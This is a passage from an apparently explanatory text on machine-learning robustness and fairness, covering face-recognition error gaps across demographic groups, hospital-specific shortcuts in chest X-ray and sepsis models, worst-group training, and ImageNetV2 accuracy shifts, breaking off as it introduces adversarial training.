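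In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered to software developers. The error rates were:

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
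| *Share of test set* | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The overall error rate depends on who is in the test set. With IJB-A's mix of groups and the same error rate for each group, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been 2.2% and IBM's 5.1%.

Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so image quality could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African portraits, which matched the European ones in resolution, had consistent lighting and showed both lighter and darker people. On these portraits, Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on men or lighter women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker women.

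*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Microsoft's error on darker women fell to about 1.5%, but IBM's was still about 17%. Two companies that the first audit had not named did worse. Amazon's classifier erred on 31.37% of darker women and Kairos's on 22.50%, although their overall errors were 8.66% and 6.60%.

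Microsoft's error on darker women fell by about 19 points, which lowered its average error on the parliamentary portraits by about 4 points. The same improvement would have lowered its average error on IJB-A by less than 1 point, because darker women make up only 4.4% of that benchmark. Some of the improvement may be specific to these portraits, because the first paper described the test set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it. Companies can also choose which answers to count. IBM reported an error of 3.46% on darker women in its own version of the test, but it counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the re-audit counted every answer.

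### Matching identity

A face recognition system uses a neural network, trained on photographs labelled by identity, to turn each face into a list of numbers. The system then calculates a similarity score for two lists and reports a match if the score reaches a *threshold*. A *false positive* is a match between two different people, and a *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. The people the system compares in use were usually not in the training photographs. A group counts as missing if the network was trained on too few faces like theirs to learn what distinguishes one from another.

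Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets. A few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

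False negatives depended heavily on how the photographs were taken. On mugshots, which police take with a standardised set-up, white and African American faces had the lowest false negative rates. On border photographs, which often fall short of the standards, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page with tables from March 2025, gives the examples of poor lighting, which underexposes dark skin, and cameras not adjusted for height, which photograph very tall or short people at an angle. Better photography can reduce these errors without changing the training data. It would help less with false positives, which vary between groups even when the images are good.

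### One threshold for everyone

Most operators apply the same threshold to everyone. For its comparison of false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match, is 0.00003. It then compares the rates of 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. The overall rate is a weighted average,

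$$\text{FMR}(T) = \sum_g \pi_g \Pr(s \ge T \mid \text{different people from group } g)$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $s$ the similarity score and $\pi_g$ the share of comparisons that come from group $g$.

Suppose the similarity scores between photographs of different people follow bell curves of equal width in groups A and B, but B's curve is centred one standard deviation higher. If 5% of comparisons come from B, an overall false match rate of 0.00003 requires a threshold 4.32 standard deviations above A's centre. The false match rate is then about 0.000008 in A and 0.00045 in B, which is 15 times the overall rate. If half the comparisons came from B, the same overall rate would require a higher threshold, and B's rate would be about twice the overall rate. A threshold chosen for the overall rate therefore gives a high-scoring group its highest false match rate when that group makes up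 a small share of comparisons.

Many academic studies do not detect differences in false positive rates between groups because they compare false negatives at equal false positive rates, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues criticise this practice and ask for both error rates at the threshold operators would use. A deployed system could also use separate thresholds to equalise false positives, but it would first have to determine which group the person in a photograph belongs to.

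### The UK police database

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), UK police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They submit an image of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and face recognition software returns a list of possible matches. In December 2025 the government published the UK measurement institute's test of this software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5.

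The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody images, split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database. The next table gives the share of searches that found the right person, followed by the share of searches for absent people that returned a false match. These rates are per search of the whole database, so they are much higher than NIST's rates per pair of photographs.

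| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

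As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the rates for Black and white subjects shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but the ratio between them grows from about 4 to about 140. Bell curves with different centres produce the same pattern. The ratio of 140 is very rough, because the standard error of the rate for white subjects is as large as the rate itself.

The overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 comes from a test in which 42% of the volunteers were white. Weighting the three ethnic groups by their shares in the census of England and Wales would reduce it to about 0.7% without changing any group's own rate. An operator willing to accept 2.7% overall could then lower the threshold, which would raise the rate for Black people well above 5.5%.

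An operator could instead set the threshold based on the group with the most false positives. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 reduces the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, but also lowers the rate of correct matches by 1.6 points. Raising it to 0.90 eliminates the remaining false positives, but the software then finds 99.0% of Asian men and only 83.0% of Black men. A false positive can bring an innocent person in the database under suspicion, while a miss leaves a suspect unidentified.

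Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, then reversed the decision a month later. According to police documents, the share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. These percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct.

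The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says it finds the true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, hit rates that high occur at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is roughly 10% or more. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match before anyone acts on it, but the laboratory did not test how well these two catch the software's mistakes.

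The software dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests the planned replacement, which comes from another company. On the same volunteers, this algorithm found every correct match and returned no false ones at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on its own scale. At a much higher threshold of 7,727, the hit rate fell to 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men.

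So a more accurate algorithm can separate the scores of matching and non-matching faces enough for one threshold to suit every group. The test supports this only for clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. The sample was also small, with only 60 Black women among the volunteers. If none of them produced a false match, as many as 5% of Black women overall might still produce one.

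### Whether the training data is the cause

Buolamwini and Gebru could count the faces in public test sets, but none of the three companies stated what data it had trained on. Nobody outside the companies could check whether darker-skinned women were scarce in that data, so the evidence that it caused the failures is mostly indirect.

The re-audit provides some evidence that training data contributed to the gap. The companies removed much of the gap within months, so the faces and cameras did not make it inevitable. IBM and Microsoft credited broader training data, but they did not publish its composition and may have changed the models or the training procedure at the same time.

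NIST's result for Chinese algorithms is more informative because NIST tested every developer's algorithms on the same photographs. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, or if cameras recorded them badly, every algorithm should have done poorly on them. Chinese developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, which would explain their better results, but they may also have tested and tuned their systems on different people. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (2019) reproduces a NIST announcement in which Grother said of the differences that "we do not explore what might cause" them. NIST's current page lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause.

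The difference between women and men is harder to explain this way because it runs in the same direction across algorithms. Women may be scarce in nearly every developer's training photographs; an estimated 77.5% of the faces in one standard celebrity test set were male. But the networks may also rely on features that vary less among women. In the UK test, at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a general shortage of Black faces can't be the whole explanation.

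A balanced training set does not guarantee equal errors across groups. In the error model of Rolf and colleagues, equal numbers of examples produce equal errors only if the groups are also equally hard to learn. In face recognition, false positives at a fixed threshold depend on the extreme upper end of each group's scores, which can differ between two groups even when the network's average training loss is low in both.

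A direct test would be to train the same network on photographs with different shares of each group, then measure false matches and false non-matches at one threshold. Alloula and colleagues did something similar with medical images and found that increasing a subgroup's share of the training data did not always improve performance on that subgroup.

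## Hospital models that fail at other hospitals

Researchers can test the effect of training data more directly with chest X-rays than with commercial face classifiers, because several hospitals have released large collections of scans. Researchers can train a network on one hospital's scans, test it on another's, then change the training data and see how the results change.

### Pneumonia and the signature of a hospital

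In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 scans from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network, three US hospital systems. They trained three neural networks to detect pneumonia, one on scans from NIH, one on scans from Mount Sinai and one on both. They tested all three on new patients from those two hospitals and on patients from Indiana, which had supplied no training scans.

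Their measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Training scans | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
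| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other than at their own. They also scored lower in Indiana, but only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but within either hospital it did only about as well as the network trained there. Its combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so in nearly three quarters of the pairs that make up the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the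 hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital a scan came from was right about more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

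The drop in Indiana would be serious for a screening programme. When the researchers set the threshold for each test set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at those hospitals and 77% in Indiana.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

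| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more disease rates differed between the training hospitals, the better a patient's hospital predicted the disease, and the better the network scored on patients from those hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored almost the same in Indiana as at the training hospitals. Its Indiana scores also appear to fall as the rates diverge, but the evidence for this is weaker because the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap.

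The hospitals also differed in what they counted as pneumonia and in which patients they scanned. Mount Sinai's labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, and most of its scans were of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Part of the drop in performance between hospitals in the first experiment may therefore reflect a change in the task.

### Breaking the link between source and disease

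Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call it *provenance shift* when the relation between the source of the data and the label changes after training. Let $s$ stand for the features of a scan or a clinical note that reveal its source but carry no other information about the disease. What a model can infer from them is

$$P(\text{disease} \mid s) = \sum_z P(\text{disease} \mid z)\, P(z \mid s)$$

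where $z$ is the source. The second factor is reliable, because Mount Sinai's scans continue to look like Mount Sinai's scans. The first is only correct while the hospital's disease rate stays the same. For a scan that is clearly from Mount Sinai, the sum is 34.2% before the network has taken the lungs into account. If the hospital started to X-ray every patient on admission and the rate fell to 5%, the network would still start from 34.2%. A model can therefore fail at a hospital that supplied its training data. Tan and colleagues give a similar example with notes about substance abuse, where one site first selects patients who are likely to have the problem and later includes everyone.

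Their toolkit contains nineteen training methods, including group DRO, the worst-group training described earlier. In their experiments with text classifiers, simply removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. Zech and colleagues did the same with their 5% and 5% training set.

Balancing by discarding scans can lose much of the data, though. To bring Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate down to NIH's this way, a developer would have to discard all but about 340 of the 14,515 positive scans. Importance weighting keeps these scans but gives them so little weight that the effective sample shrinks in much the same way.

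### COVID-19 detectors with no overlap between sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. Many of these teams had taken all their positive scans from one collection and all their negative scans from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore also separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

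DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a detector on positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH collection, which predates the pandemic. The detector did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on scans from Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish scans also did badly on the first set, which surprised the researchers because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

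The researchers considered two other explanations for the drop. One was that large networks are especially prone to learning such differences, but simpler models had the same problem. The other was that the published images showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which included patients with a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when they counted Spanish scans as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

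They also swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This is stronger evidence than a map of the regions a network responds to, because it shows that changing the marker changes the prediction.

Reweighting cannot repair a training set that contains no COVID-19 patients scanned at NIH. The developer has to collect positive and negative scans from the same places.

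*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset before using it. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can distinguish the positive scans from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. However, a detective can only find a property that its designers thought to test for.

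### Why the test score cannot choose the right model

Suppose one network learns to detect COVID-19 from the lungs, while another learns to detect it from the markers in the corner of the scan. If the markers match the diagnosis perfectly in the data, both networks could get a perfect score on held-out scans. At a hospital that uses the same marker for everyone, only the first would still work.

This problem is called *underspecification* because the training data and the objective do not determine which of several models is the right one. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and repeating it with another seed can produce a model that makes its predictions differently. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described models that differed only in their seed and had equal test scores, but behaved differently when the data shifted. Test scores give a developer no basis for choosing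 between such models. More test scans from the same source would make the scores more precise but would not help, because the models are equally good on that source.

Testing on scans from another hospital can distinguish the two networks in the example, but not every pair. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at two hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their detectors' performance, even though some of that performance carried over to new hospitals.

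Treatment can create a similar shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention that NIH scans labelled with pneumothorax (air around the lung) often show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could do well in tests at every hospital. It would then miss untreated patients in the emergency department, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

In a PLOS Biology essay, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that no test set can capture all the variation a model will encounter in an open-ended task. One of their examples is a network trained to identify animals in camera-trap photographs, using more than 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on similar images, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other American datasets. They recommend that researchers state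 where they expect a score to hold and let users try the model on their own labelled images. They selected their examples of failure, so the essay can't be used to estimate how often models fail to transfer.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model reached far more patients than these research networks. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff about patients at risk.

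In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, which they described as substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

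Epic and the researchers who tested its sepsis model had measured different things. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can predict billing codes well and still be poor at identifying which patients need treatment. In that case the problem is the developer's choice of label, and using the same label with a broader sample of hospitals would not solve it.

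*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the sepsis model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's prediction tools in general also had lower and more variable scores in outside studies than in the company's own.

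Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same coefficients at every hospital. Hospitals can train the second version on their own past patients. It also uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis based on organ damage and suspected infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each had tuned it on local data.

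| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests at three sites. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. But Epic had also changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from local training. Every site had tuned the new version, so nobody could measure how well it would have done without tuning.

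Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The differences in AUC, however, may reflect harder cases rather than failures of transfer. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres, where more patients develop sepsis during their stay, and the researchers note that such cases are harder to predict. A lower AUC there may be the best any model could achieve.

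Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. At Epic's recommendation, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within their first hour at the hospital before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and a hospital would have no reliable prediction for those patients. The alerts were also live during the study, so a false alarm could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which then counted as evidence of suspected infection and made the alarm appear correct. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model was introduced.

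### Worst-case training on patient records

Hospitals also need models that work for all the kinds of patients they treat. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues used the records of about 264,000 patients from three databases to test whether worst-case training can produce such models. Their models predicted death in hospital, stays of a week or more, readmission within 30 days and death in intensive care. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity.

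One study compared ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) on all patients with several alternatives: training on one group only, training on batches with equal numbers from each group, selecting models by their score on the worst-performing group, and training with five versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). With few exceptions, none of these did better than ERM on average, on the worst-performing group or on any other group.

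ERM predicted death in hospital less well for older patients. Its AUC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 and 0.73 for those aged 75 to 90. DRO across age groups did not close this gap and made predictions worse for some groups, particularly younger ones. The simpler alternatives produced a few small gains. For example, balanced batches roughly halved the calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual death rates) for Black patients.

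Differences in death rates explain part of the difficulty. In the largest database, 4.1% of the oldest group died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a mean cross-entropy loss (the training loss) of about 0.171 in the older group and 0.037 in the younger. Group DRO on the raw loss would therefore concentrate on the older group even if predictions for that group couldn't be improved. One of the five versions subtracted this baseline from each group's loss. It harmed performance the least across age groups but didn't beat ERM either.

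Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require more data from it or a less noisy prediction task. This fits the view that changing the objective cannot make up for missing information. But their test patients came from the same databases as their training patients, so the results provide little evidence about whether worst-case training would help at a new hospital.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) later applied Agarwal and Zhang's regret criterion to patient data in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. They grouped patients by the tests they had received, because records with fewer tests give a model less to predict from, and minimised the worst group's regret. To estimate the lowest loss attainable for each group, they trained separate models on that group and measured the loss on held-out patients. They then lowered each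 estimate by a margin, which was larger for small groups because their estimates are less certain.

On three medical datasets, the method reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. The objective alone doesn't explain this reduction, because the method also lets groups with no tests in common benefit from one another's data. The gains appeared where groups differed in how low their loss could go or had too little data of their own to train a good model.

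### What studies of commercial products report

A hospital buying a model can rarely find out how well it works for different groups of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 83 studies reported performance separately by sex, age, or race or ethnicity, and six of those did not say how many patients were in each group. Eight studies gave both performance and patient numbers by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report subgroup results.

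Overall results place only a weak limit on how badly a product may do for one group. If a product detects a share $S$ of all cases and a group makes up a share $x$ of them, the lowest possible detection rate in the group is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

If women make up 47% of cases, a model that detects 84% of all cases could detect as few as 66% of the cases in women. A model that detects 86% of all cases could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of them.

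Asking for separate results for men and women doesn't help if the study is too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in their review may have too few patients to make this comparison reliably. One dataset had 1,232 patients and would have needed about 1,400 of each sex.

### Retraining locally or building one model for everyone

A model trained for one hospital can use information that a model meant for every hospital has to ignore. If pneumonia is common among patients whom Mount Sinai X-rays with a portable scanner, a model that gives a higher probability of pneumonia for images from that scanner will be more accurate there. Relying on the scanner is a mistake only when the model is used at another hospital or Mount Sinai changes how it uses the scanner.

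Hospitals change over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 detector on scans one institution had collected up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out scans from that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected up to January 2022.

Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' network distinguished inpatient scans from emergency department scans without error. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. A model trained and tested at Mount Sinai could have relied on the difference between departments to predict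 pneumonia without anyone knowing.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases to train a model. Indiana's 39 scans with pneumonia were too few even to measure performance precisely. Tuning a shared model needs less data than training a new one, but it creates a different model at each hospital, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of the Epic model, and Wong and colleagues had tested it at four.

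The case for a single model depends on pooling data from many hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana (0.815) even though it had learned a shortcut, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of the other two networks. Pooling is safer if developers first equalise disease rates between sources, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help the network predict disease. Whichever approach a hospital takes, it still has to choose an alert threshold using its own patients' data, because even the locally tuned versions of the Epic model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases. The most cautious way is to run the model silently at first and compare its scores with patients' outcomes before any alert can influence treatment.

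## ImageNet classifiers, adversarial training and CLIP

When a chest X-ray model moves to another hospital, the patients, the scanners and the definition of the disease may all change at once. Image classification researchers instead collected a second set of test images for ImageNet and tried to keep everything else the same. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair", and was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers.

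### A second test set from the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original team's procedure. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for photographs from a similar period, then showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick the ones that showed a given class. The grids included images from the original test set, so the researchers could also measure the *selection frequency* of those images, which is the share of workers who pick an image. For each class, they drew ten new images with selection frequencies like those of the originals and removed any mislabelled ones. The resulting 10,000 images make up ImageNetV2.

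| Classifier | Accuracy, original set | Accuracy, new set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress on the benchmark, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

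Chance can't explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way. A more worrying explanation was that developers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, so that the old scores were inflated. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found a slight tendency in the other direction:

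$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. Each point that developers had gained on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new ones. This doesn't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, but it does show that the progress was real.

The remaining explanation is a difference between the two sets of images. To test how much the choice of images affects accuracy, the researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. Models lost an average of 11.8 points on ImageNetV2, where the average selection frequency was 73%. They lost 3.2 points on a set with an average frequency of 85% and gained 2.1 points on one with an average of 93%. Average accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across the three sets, even though every image came from Flickr and had a correct label.

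Selection frequency does not fully explain the original drop, because images in the old test set had an average selection frequency of 71%, almost the same as in ImageNetV2. Nobody had identified what made the new images harder for the models. People classify the two sets about equally well, so the new images don't seem to be harder for them. If that is right, a better model could avoid most of the drop.

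### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the ranking could survive. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

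$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test set has a larger $\mu$, which lowers every accuracy but leaves the more skilled classifier ahead. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the *probit* transform, to both sides gives a linear function of $s$. The transformed accuracies on two test sets are therefore linear functions of each other:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v$$

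The table above closely fits this model. A line through AlexNet and PNASNet on the probit scale predicts 62.0% accuracy for VGG-19 on the new set, and its actual accuracy was 61.9%. The model works because a single number describes each classifier. If some classifiers were better at dark photographs and others at cluttered ones, a new mix of images could change their accuracy ranking.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other data, using more than 3,000 models. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first and tested them on both. They then fitted a straight line to the probit-transformed accuracies and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

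| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

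On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours and modern neural networks fall on the same line relating accuracy on the two test sets. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images only moves it along this line. More data from the same distribution therefore raises accuracy on both test sets, but doesn't make the model more robust than its standard test accuracy would predict.

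This makes raw accuracy on a shifted test set a poor measure of whether a robustness method works, since anything that improves a model in general will raise it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose subtracting what the line predicts. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy $x$ reach, a model's *effective robustness* is

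$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

For example, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet will reach about 63% on ImageNetV2. A model that reached 69% instead would have an effective robustness of 6 points.

A method can raise effective robustness by lowering standard accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also measure *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on shifted data compared with the same model without the method. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

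### Training against small pixel changes

Much of the early work on robust classifiers dealt with *adversarial examples*, images that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The changes can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Adversarial training* tries to prevent this by minimising the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

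$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

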